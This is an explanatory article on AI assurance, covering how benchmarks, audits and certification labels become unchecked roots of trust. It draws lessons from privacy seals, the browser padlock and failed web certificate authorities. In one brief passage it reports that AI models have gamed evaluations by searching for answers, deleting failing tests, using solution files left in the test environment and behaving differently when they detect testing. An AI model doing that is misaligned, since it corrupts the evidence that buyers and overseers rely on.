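# When safety checking tools become roots of trust in AI assurance

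## What does it mean for a safety check to become a root of trust?

AI assurance is the work of producing and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. A hospital buying a chatbot for its patients will rarely test the underlying model in depth. It will decide based on the developer's published scores, a public ranking, and perhaps an outside auditor's report. Each of these comes from a *checker*, a tool or organisation whose verdict others use to decide whether a system is acceptable. The hospital is a *relying party*, a person or organisation that acts on a checker's verdict. A checker becomes a *root of trust* when relying parties act on its verdict without checking it, so that other judgements depend on it.

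### The term in computer security

When a computer starts up, each piece of software can inspect the next one before handing over control, but nothing has inspected the first. Designers therefore give the first step to a small component, often a separate chip, kept separate from the rest of the software. Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, an explainer from the industry body that writes standards for such chips, describes how this component starts a "chain of trust": the machine boots only after the component has confirmed that no malicious code is present. Confidence in everything later in the chain depends on how trustworthy that first component is.

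The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the American standards agency, gives two definitions. The shorter is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The longer adds that such components "must be secure by design". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security dictionary, quotes an international standard that explains why. The component must always behave as expected because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Detecting it would require a second component to monitor the first, and that second component would then be the root of trust.

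*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a trustworthy system as a trusted system that also warrants the trust, because someone can convincingly validate its behaviour, for instance by reviewing its code. A component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. The web's best-known example is the certificate authority, an organisation that vouches to web browsers that an encryption key belongs to a given website. Popular browsers come with an initial file of certificates that they accept without testing, and Shirey calls that acceptance "a matter of policy and choice".

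The idea applies to AI assurance with some adjustment. A computer cannot detect errors in its own root of trust. Someone with enough resources usually could check an AI leaderboard or an auditor, but people mostly don't. "Unchecked" here therefore describes a habit of the people relying on them, which can change. Chip designers also know that they are building a root of trust, and they keep it small and hardened. A research team that assembles a set of test questions to compare a few models usually hasn't planned for the strangers who later come to rely on it.

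### From system to checker to relying party

In AI assurance, a developer supplies a particular version of a system with particular settings. The checker applies some procedure to it and collects a lot of detail, such as transcripts, scores and interview notes. It then reduces this detail to a verdict, which may be a number, a rank, a pass or a few paragraphs of opinion. The relying party sees the verdict, often second-hand, and buys, deploys, writes about or permits the product.

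Parties beyond the first may also rely on a verdict. Finance has long worked this way, and NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, presents it as a model. Payroll processors and firms that value securities rely on other companies' audited statements and supply their own. The agency argues that every organisation in such a chain should be responsible for assuring its own part. That works well as long as each one checks something, but if they only pass on the same verdict, ten organisations may have accepted a product that only one of them examined.

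The meaning of the verdict depends on the kind of check behind it. An *evaluation* is a test of how an AI system behaves under stated conditions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems, and a *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or by users' votes. When a task has no answer key, the scorer may be an *automated judge*, an AI model that scores another AI model's outputs. A *third-party audit* is an outside body's examination of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. An *endorsement* is a general statement that a product or company deserves trust, which goes beyond the result of any particular test. The following example uses invented figures for the hospital's chatbot to show how these differ.

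| Kind of statement | What a good result amounts to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | This version gave acceptable answers to 94% of our test questions, under these settings | Other questions, other settings, later versions |
| Benchmark score | The model got 94% on a fixed set of medical questions | Whether patients ask such questions, and whether the model met them in training |
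| Leaderboard rank | The model scored higher, or won more votes, than the others listed | Whether any model on the list is good enough for a hospital |
| Third-party audit | An outside body examined named claims or practices and found that they meet a stated standard | Whatever the standard omits |
| Certification | An outside body formally states that the product fulfils listed requirements | Whether those requirements cover the hospital's risks |
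| Endorsement | The chatbot deserves trust | Nothing, and no single test could support that |

People in the field use these words differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

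Product testing has an older and stricter vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines testing as determining a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. A test can therefore produce a number without any judgment of whether that number is good enough. An audit must compare the auditor's findings with requirements set beforehand. A "third party" assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user of the product. If the company controls an outside consultant, the consultant's work still counts as the company assessing itself.

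Certification is narrower than its reputation suggests. Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry from the European data project, quotes the standard's definition of certification as an attestation by a third party. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, defines an attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, and notes that it does not by itself "provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

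AI assurance includes all of these activities. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) treat audits as a large part of assurance. They say audits mainly cover what a finished system does, while assurance also covers how an organisation designed, built and deployed it. Other writers use "audit" for both. What an auditor vouches for also varies a good deal with the level of the audit.

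Even a plain benchmark score can be read as two different claims. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers nearly always care about the latter, which is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population.

### Three marks of a root of trust

Most checkers are not roots of trust. Three marks pick out those that are.

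*Relying parties act on the verdict without checking it.* They may lack access to the system, or the skill or money to repeat the work. Outside evaluators exist partly to fill this gap, but then the evaluator has to be trusted. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, starts from the observation that the outside experts "must themselves be trusted". The organisation wants that trust to be "well-founded and demonstrable", and its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* asks policymakers to prioritise mechanisms for establishing it, which implies that such mechanisms are still weak. They also cannot remove the root altogether. If a second body inspects the checker and everyone accepts the second body's word, that body becomes the new root. This may still be an improvement, since the second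 body may be more careful or have less to gain.

*People who rely on the checker can inherit its errors without noticing.* A developer whose sound product wrongly fails has every reason to complain, and will probably bring evidence. But when an unsafe product wrongly passes, the developer and the buyer both get the result they wanted, and the verdict looks exactly like a correct one. The result is *false assurance*, confidence based on a passing verdict for an unsafe system. It can last until the system does visible harm, and even then people may blame the product and never examine the checker.

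*It is hard to replace.* Contracts name it, software calls it automatically, and years of earlier results can be interpreted only on its scale. A relying party that loses faith in its checker may also find few or no alternatives. The British technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* reports that third-party providers struggle with skills shortages and the pace of AI development, which restricts the market's growth and quality.

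The danger is smaller when any one of the three marks is missing. A buyer who repeats a sample of the tests is using the checker as one piece of evidence among others. If errors show up within days, experience corrects them, and if a rival checker is available, relying parties can drop a poor one. All three marks come in degrees, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a given checker has become a root of trust.

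A root of trust resembles what engineers call a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it. But a root of trust can fail while appearing to work perfectly, unlike the usual example of a dead power supply, which everyone notices at once.

### Four ways it can fail

*The verdict is wrong.* This can happen without bad faith. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a model degraded by compression or a software bug, which is hard to detect from the overall scores. Evaluators then report on something other than the model customers use. The network also describes a slower error, in which evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards what a machine can score easily and away from what they meant to measure. A checker with a financial interest in the outcome is more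 likely to make errors, particularly in one direction.

A checker can apply its procedure faithfully and still mislead if those it checks game the test, because the score no longer measures the quality it was meant to represent. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if everyone scores 95% on the benchmarks, companies may be training their models on them. Sometimes the models themselves game the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guide includes examples of models that search for the answers online, delete the tests they are failing or find solution files left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested.

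An attacker who takes over the checker can make any system pass, and relying parties will trust the result as they trusted earlier ones. Many checking tools also need privileged access to the systems they inspect, which the attacker would gain too.

A checker can stop providing usable verdicts because its organisation closes, its service goes down, or the people who recognised its verdicts suddenly withdraw recognition. Relying parties know at once that they have no verdict, and they must either halt or carry on unchecked. The damage depends mostly on how hard the checker is to replace.

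A defence against one of these failures may not help with another, or may even make it worse. For example, keeping benchmark questions private makes it harder to train on them, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions were any good.

### A thousand flawed products

A simple calculation shows what changes when many parties share one checker. Suppose a thousand products all contain the same kind of flaw, each goes to its own checker, and each checker independently misses 5% of flaws. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 flawed products get through. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the number that get through will nearly always fall between 30 and 70.

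If all 1,000 products instead go to a single checker with a 5% chance of being blind to this flaw, there is a 5% chance that all of them get through and a 95% chance that none do. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218. With separate checkers, the chance of all 1,000 getting through is 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

Whether this matters depends on how harms add up. If a thousand failures do exactly twenty times the damage of fifty, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. Often a thousand failures will do more damage than that, because an attacker who learns of the flaw can use it everywhere on the same day, and a thousand hospitals hit at once cannot all borrow staff from one another.

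Whether the products share one checker or use separate ones, each buyer faces the same 5% chance that the flaw slipped past, so no buyer has a selfish reason to pay for a separate checker. The extra danger appears only across all the products together, and it falls on regulators, insurers and the public. The shared checker will also tend to look better, because nineteen times in twenty it catches every flawed product, while separate checkers nearly always let a few dozen through. But when separate checkers miss some, others will have caught the same kind of flaw in about 950 products, and anyone who compares the verdicts can see that something is wrong. When the shared checker misses the flaw, there is no second verdict to compare with its own.

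Real cases lie between these extremes. Checkers that are separate in name may use the same test questions or automated judge, and a shared checker will usually catch a flaw in at least one of the products that have it.

### Why people share checkers anyway

Checking AI systems is expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market to do this responsibly. Cisco recently built an internal benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. A hospital or town council can't buy that information or build its own benchmark. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations that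 develop or deploy AI lack the resources to design their own assurance process. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though it acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

For such organisations, the realistic alternative to a shared checker is often the vendor's word, and even a flawed outside check may well be better than that. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a newsletter post by fathomai, says evaluators aim to supply evidence that deployers, regulators and the public can use in place of a vendor's self-assessment.

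Common tools also make results comparable. If two laboratories grade answers by different rules, a gap between their scores may come from the rules rather than the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants evaluators to apply the same criteria and graders to every model in a comparison. It also recommends shared testing software, such as the Inspect and Moonshot frameworks, because writing everything from scratch introduces mistakes and makes results hard to reproduce. NTIA likewise favours replicable methods and standard report formats, with allowance for differences between systems such as driverless cars and programs that mark exams.

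A shared checker can also be better, since a thousand relying parties can pool what each would have spent on a mediocre check. If pooling cuts the chance that the checker can't detect a flaw from 5% to 1%, the average number of flawed products that get through falls from 50 to 10, though the worst case is still 1,000.

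## Why are test results read as endorsements?

People read test results as endorsements partly because the results usually reach the hospital second-hand, losing conditions with each retelling. People also read more into a mark than its issuer intended, and the companies most eager to display a mark don't always deserve it.

### How a finding loses its conditions

The table below traces a test of the hospital's chatbot, using invented wording. A system card is a developer's document describing a new model and the tests it went through.

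| Step | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | "Version 2.1, with web search off, gave acceptable answers to 94% of 500 English questions, as graded by an automated judge" | Nothing yet |
| System card | "In outside testing, the model gave acceptable answers to 94% of medical questions" | Version, settings, language, grader |
| Press release | "Independent experts found our chatbot 94% safe" | That the score came from a sample of questions |
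| Headline | "Chatbot passes medical safety test" | The score, and the fact that nobody had set a pass mark |
| Purchasing checklist | "Independently safety tested: yes" | What the test was |

A test result can come to be read as an endorsement without anyone lying. Each writer shortens the previous version for readers with less time, without going back to the test report, so any condition one writer drops is missing from later versions. The worst step is probably from press release to headline, where a measured rate becomes a pass. The checklist records only a tick, which a score of 64% would also have earned.

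The same widening occurred in a single sentence about a real release. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first test results, on five unnamed language models. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that several models' replies to science questions were "on par with those given by PhD-level experts". The article described this as "a PhD-equivalent level of knowledge in chemistry and biology", and concluded that people could use the models "to obtain expert-level knowledge". These are three different claims. A set of questions can support a claim about answers to such questions, but it can't cover everything a chemist with a doctorate knows, and it gives only indirect evidence of what an untrained person could get out of the model.

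To learn how much an AI helps people do a task, testers need experiments with human participants. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without the AI, and warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The news article overgeneralized the result in a way that made the models look more dangerous, so a wish to flatter the product cannot explain the error. When a company summarizes the results, it also decides which tests to mention. In criticism quoted by Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that companies can game an assessment by strategically choosing which evaluations to include.

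### What people took the padlock to mean

Readers can also read too much into a mark that nobody has shortened. For years browsers showed a padlock beside a web address when the connection to the site was encrypted, which stops outsiders from reading or altering data in transit. The padlock did not indicate whether the site's owner was honest.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google surveyed 1,880 American users of the company's Chrome browser. Each participant saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with one of three address bars, chosen at random. One had the padlock, one had a "tune" icon of the kind that usually marks settings, and one had no icon. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and ticked whatever they thought it meant. Most (70%) ticked that the connection was secure, but 74% ticked that the website was, and 51% that it was safe to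 enter data there. Only 11% ticked connection security alone. Another 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected other protections without it.

Among participants who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, against 75% of those who understood it. Of all participants who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw the tune icon and 50% of those who saw no icon.

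Participants then saw the panel that opens behind the icon, which accurately states that the "connection is secure". Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose from about one in five to 78% after they read the panel. It settled their doubts about the shop even though it described only the connection.

These were stated intentions about a hypothetical purchase, and the researchers suspect that people think about the padlock much less when nobody asks them about trust. The older experiments they cite only partly support this. Schechter and colleagues removed the security indicators from a simulated bank site, and every participant typed in a password anyway. Ma and colleagues found that more people clicked on phishing links, or entered passwords on the fake sites behind them, when signs of encryption were present. Many people evidently overlook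 security indicators, but the indicators can still mislead those who notice them.

Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the lock with a version of the tune icon. The lock had drawn attention to an extra protection when encryption was rare, but encryption had since become the norm. Chrome's developers had already redesigned the lock in 2016 because so many users misunderstood it, yet in a 2021 survey only 11% of participants correctly understood its meaning. The post calls the misunderstanding "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites use encryption too.

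### Who applies for the seal

A mark can mislead even when the checker is competent, because the buyer sees only products whose makers applied. Suppose that 20% of products are unsafe, and that a check passes 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. If the makers of 1,000 products all apply, 760 of the 800 safe products pass, and so do 60 of the 200 unsafe ones. Unsafe products make up 60 of the 820 that pass, or about 7%, so the check cuts the buyer's risk by almost two thirds.

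Now suppose that makers submit 30% of unsafe products for the check but only 10% of safe ones, perhaps because makers of unsafe products have more need to reassure buyers. The applicants are then 80 safe products and 60 unsafe ones, of which 76 and 18 pass. Unsafe products make up 19% of those that pass (18 of 94) and 20% of all products, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the seal.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

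odds that a sealed product is unsafe = (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.30 ÷ 0.95) × 3 ≈ 0.237

Odds of 0.237 equal a probability of 0.237 ÷ 1.237, or 19%. The first bracket is the odds that a product is unsafe before anyone looks at the seal, the second is the effect of the check, and the 3 is how many times as likely makers of unsafe products are to apply. Once they are more than about 3.2 times as likely to apply (0.95 ÷ 0.30), the seal is evidence that a product is unsafe. At six times as likely, 32% of sealed products are unsafe.

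Nothing would look odd in the checker's own results. It still rejects 70% of unsafe applicants, and the unsafe share falls from 43% of applicants to 19% of passes. Its rejections would be very useful to buyers, since 42 of the 46 products that fail in this example are unsafe, but makers don't advertise failures.

Edelman (2009) showed in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a certificate should raise a rational consumer's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Economists call the opposite pattern adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to take part. The same condition explains why the padlock can't help anyone tell honest sites from dishonest ones if nearly all of both have encryption.

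### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Edelman tested the condition on TRUSTe, a company whose privacy seal appeared on well-known sites such as eBay's registration page. He used data on roughly half a million popular websites, collected by the firm SiteAdvisor. Its software visited sites automatically, gave each web form its own email address, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal.

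The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held, though more weakly, among only the sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. The membership seems to have worsened over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that sites' later behaviour matched their earlier behaviour.

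TRUSTe's procedures help explain this. It relied largely on sites' own descriptions of their practices, and the sites paid for their certificates. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certifications in ten years and had not required any member to make a change in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

TRUSTe disputed the findings, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme like its own would err in the other direction. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members, and that a database error had put a third on its list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

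The objection about privacy has merit, because a site could bombard its customers with email without breaking any of TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's data therefore can't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. They do show that the seal was worse than useless as evidence of a site's general decency, which is what he believed ordinary users took it to be.

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every company each year but had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also given clients model wording for their privacy policies that called it a non-profit. This was true when clients copied it, but TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 and, according to the complaint, didn't make them update the text. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, and the final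 order (FTC, 2015) barred it from misrepresenting its certification process or giving others the means to do so.

The agency had once been a relying party of sorts. Edelman recounts that in 1999 it backed private seal programmes, naming TRUSTe's among them, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

### Experiments with labels for AI

Researchers have since tried similar labels on AI products. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, before and after hearing that the systems had earned a "Digital Trust Label". Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses such as route planning.

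The label's 35 criteria covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" included such things as keeping the service running. None of those categories showed how often a diagnosis would be right. Some of the 12 people interviewed separately noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 thought that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

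de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed that problem by assigning people to conditions at random. In their largest experiment, 846 participants, most of them in the UK, read about fictional AI systems. Their trust in a system's competence averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale when it had a label and 4.27 when it didn't. The label had much the same effect on a system that screened job applicants as on one that recommended music. People who had just seen a labelled system also trusted the next, unlabelled one less than other participants did (3.92 against 4.21). The researchers told participants outright that the second system had no certificate, which may have sharpened the contrast.

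An earlier experiment in the same series, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points, even though it only named the principles and gave no results for them.

Other experiments found that assurances had little or no effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that mathematical methods had proved it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance changed trust much, but news that the investment had succeeded or failed changed it a great deal. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found no general effect of seals on trust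 in AI, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, reviews these mixed results and mentions a possible explanation, the theory that labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and least with those at either extreme.

The exception that Wischnewski and colleagues found may explain much of the disagreement. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that a specialist foundation's expert panel had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission group. This description relied heavily on the authority of those bodies, and people who are ready to accept that authority may trust the product as much as they trust the issuer.

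None of these experiments included a labelled system that was unsafe, so they can't show how often a label leads people to make a bad choice. Nearly all the participants were members of the public judging imaginary products. We don't know whether hospital procurement staff read labels in the same way, and that is probably the more important question for AI assurance.

### Do disclaimers help?

AISI has been unusually blunt that its tests are not endorsements. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, says the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and adds, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." AISI has also said that the science is "too nascent" for independent tests to work as certification. When it published the results for the five models in 2024, it wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model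 was "safe" or "unsafe", and Computer Weekly quoted that sentence.

So a disclaimer can be preserved in at least one retelling, but readers also draw conclusions from the sequence of events. When a government body tests a product that then goes on sale, people used to medicines and aircraft will naturally suppose that it passed. But in 2024 companies gave AISI access voluntarily, and the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that AISI had no power to block a release. A model's release therefore didn't show what the testers thought of it.

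Nobody appears to have tested whether adding a disclaimer to an AI test result changes what buyers purchase. The nearest evidence comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Participants saw either no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread between people) and had limited effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

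People also seem to have read older trust marks as endorsements. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, but hundreds of companies kept paying for the seal every year, presumably because visitors relied on it anyway. Google redesigned the browser padlock, and most people still misread it.

This evidence is indirect. A warning about how a chatbot behaves differs from a warning about the limits of a test result, and professional buyers may read small print that the public skips. But the evidence suggests that evaluators shouldn't count on a disclaimer to stop people from reading too much into a result. A disclaimer may still protect the evaluator by making it harder for a disappointed buyer to claim that anyone promised safety.

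### The case for a rough signal

An imperfect public signal may still be better than none. Edelman notes that without one, people take excessive precautions and turn down honest sellers along with crooked ones. The padlock survey is a small example. The shop in it was legitimate, but removing the padlock reduced the share of people willing to order from 74% to 50%, which would lose the shop trade without making anyone safer.

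Not all seals are like TRUSTe's. Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal whose staff looked into applicants in some detail. Only 1% of its sites (3 of 287) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. This is consistent with closer vetting working, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The vetting also limited how many sites BBBOnLine could certify. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

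AISI makes the related argument that tests can be useful without certifying anything. Independent evaluations can verify some of a company's claims, show developers where their safeguards are weak and help governments to prepare, even if nobody believes that the model is safe.

The case is strong when the signal adds to what buyers already do, and weaker when the signal replaces their own checks. Suppose buyers in the earlier example can make a modest check that accepts 95% of safe products and half of unsafe ones. With no seal, about 12% of the products they accept are unsafe. If they skip their check and rely on a seal without adverse selection, the figure falls to 7%. If they skip their check and unsafe makers are three times as likely to apply for the seal, it rises to 19%. If they use both that same seal and their own check, it is 11%, slightly better than with no seal.

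## How have the web's certificate authorities failed, and what was done about it?

Certificate authorities were roots of trust long before anyone needed to check AI systems, and several have failed publicly. Each time, browser makers had to either keep trusting the authority or cut it off, along with the websites that used it.

### How a browser decides to trust a site

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must check that the server belongs to the bank and not to someone who has intercepted the connection. The server holds a secret number, its *private key*, and publishes a related number, its *public key*. It uses the private key to make digital signatures, which anyone can verify with the public key. A valid signature proves that the server holds the private key but not that the key belongs to the bank, which is what a certificate authority vouches for.

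The bank applies to an authority, which checks that the bank controls the web address, often by asking it to put a random code on the site. The authority then issues a certificate, a small file that contains the address, the bank's public key and an expiry date, and signs it with its own private key.

*When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, an explainer from the hosting company ITLDC, describes what the browser does next. The site sends its certificate with one or more *intermediate* certificates, in which an authority uses one of its keys to certify another. The browser follows the signatures until it reaches a *root certificate* on its own list, called a root store. If they don't lead to one, the browser warns the user.

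Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide which authorities their products accept. To be accepted, an authority must follow rules on security, audits, disclosure and how it checks applicants. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers, publishes a shared set of minimum rules.

A listed authority can vouch for almost any site, whether or not the site's owner is a customer. A Dutch authority can sign a certificate for Google, and an Indian one can sign for a French bank. So a bank gets little protection from forgery by choosing the most careful authority, because a forger will go to the most careless one.

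Suppose a browser lists 100 authorities. In a given year 99 of them each have a 0.01% chance of a serious compromise, and the last has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that a forger finds a way in is:

1 − (0.9999⁹⁹ × 0.90) ≈ 10.9%

Making the 99 good authorities perfect would lower this only to 10%, while removing the bad one would lower it to about 1%. Adding authorities never makes forgery harder, because a browser accepts a certificate from any one of them. Browser makers remove bad authorities fairly often. The blog post *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* puts the rate at roughly one every 1.25 years.

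### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of its collapse.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved from there into the office network, and on 1 July reached the servers that issued certificates. These servers were in a highly secured room with no direct internet connection, but the firewall between the parts of the network had many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through machines they already controlled. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device and worked only after someone had activated them with a smartcard. The intruder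 probably found keys already active, because some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which required an active key.

The first forgery succeeded on 10 July. The intruder took over all eight issuing servers, and Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates. There may have been more, because someone had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers. SC Media's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, which covered Fox-IT's interim findings, adds that some servers had no anti-virus software and that the passwords were weak.

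DigiNotar discovered the forged certificates on 19 July, when an automated test that had stopped working ran again and found certificates with no matching entry in the company's records. Staff revoked the forgeries they knew about, hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem. But they had missed at least one forged certificate, which covered Google's addresses.

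In August someone used that certificate in Iran to redirect people looking for Google to fake copies of its sites, where they may have entered their passwords. The table shows why nearly every browser accepted the certificate.

| Browser's check | Result for the forged Google certificate |
|---|---|
| Does the address match? | Yes |
| Do the signatures lead to a listed root? | Yes, to DigiNotar's |
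| Has the authority revoked it? | Not until 29 August |
| Does it come from an issuer that Google uses? | No, but only Chrome checked this, and only for Google's own sites |

The extra check in Chrome exposed the attack. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning the browser had displayed. Browsers query an authority's server to check whether it has revoked a certificate, so DigiNotar's logs provided a rough count of the victims. Requests about the forged certificate had come from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

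DigiNotar kept its official registration to issue legally binding signatures throughout the break-in, the forgeries and the attack. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September and put its own director in charge, but the telecoms regulator didn't end the registration until 14 September. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

The government struggled to stop using DigiNotar's certificates after it stopped trusting the company, because ministries, courts, lawyers and notaries all relied on them. The ones for government services stayed valid until 28 September, 25 days after the government withdrew its trust. A set used by the tax administration stayed valid even after the final round of revocations in November, because officials added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

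### Symantec, 2017

Symantec, which sold certificates under brand names including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, failed without a break-in. In January 2017, a message on a public Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to some questionable certificates. According to *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017), Symantec had issued several of them without a request from the domain owners.

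Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes the next failure to come to light. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates in its name without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Browsers could not distinguish these certificates from Symantec's own, because the signatures on both led back to Symantec's roots. Google also cited a separate incident in 2015 and said that it had lost confidence in Symantec because of the pattern.

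A member of the public reported the problem. Google's announcement mentions audits only as a reason to exempt a few intermediate authorities that were run by other organisations and independently audited.

Google first proposed severe measures in March, but after months of debate it settled on a slower plan that gave site owners time to replace their certificates. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the stages. Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome 66 stopped accepting those issued before June 2016, which Chromium describes as the most at-risk. Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018. Meanwhile, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

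Chrome therefore went on accepting some of Symantec's certificates for 21 months after the newsgroup message, whereas most browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week of its exposure. DigiNotar's case was more urgent because there was evidence of an actual attack, but an authority's size also protects it, even when its conduct doesn't merit protection. Symantec had far more customers, and removing it suddenly would have put warnings on all their sites at once.

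### Entrust, 2024

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) says that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it on Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

*Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) gives the Chrome team's reasons. Entrust had broken the industry's rules many times, sometimes knowingly. It had reported incidents late and incompletely, failed to identify their causes, blamed others and broken earlier promises to improve. Google gave it two chances to explain itself and found the second report only "superficially improved". *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published a few hours before Google's decision, described persistent problems going back to 2020.

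Dickson cites Entrust's own incident reports and its handling of them over six years, and the list of reasons includes no auditor's findings. Google does not allege in either statement that anyone used an Entrust certificate in an attack.

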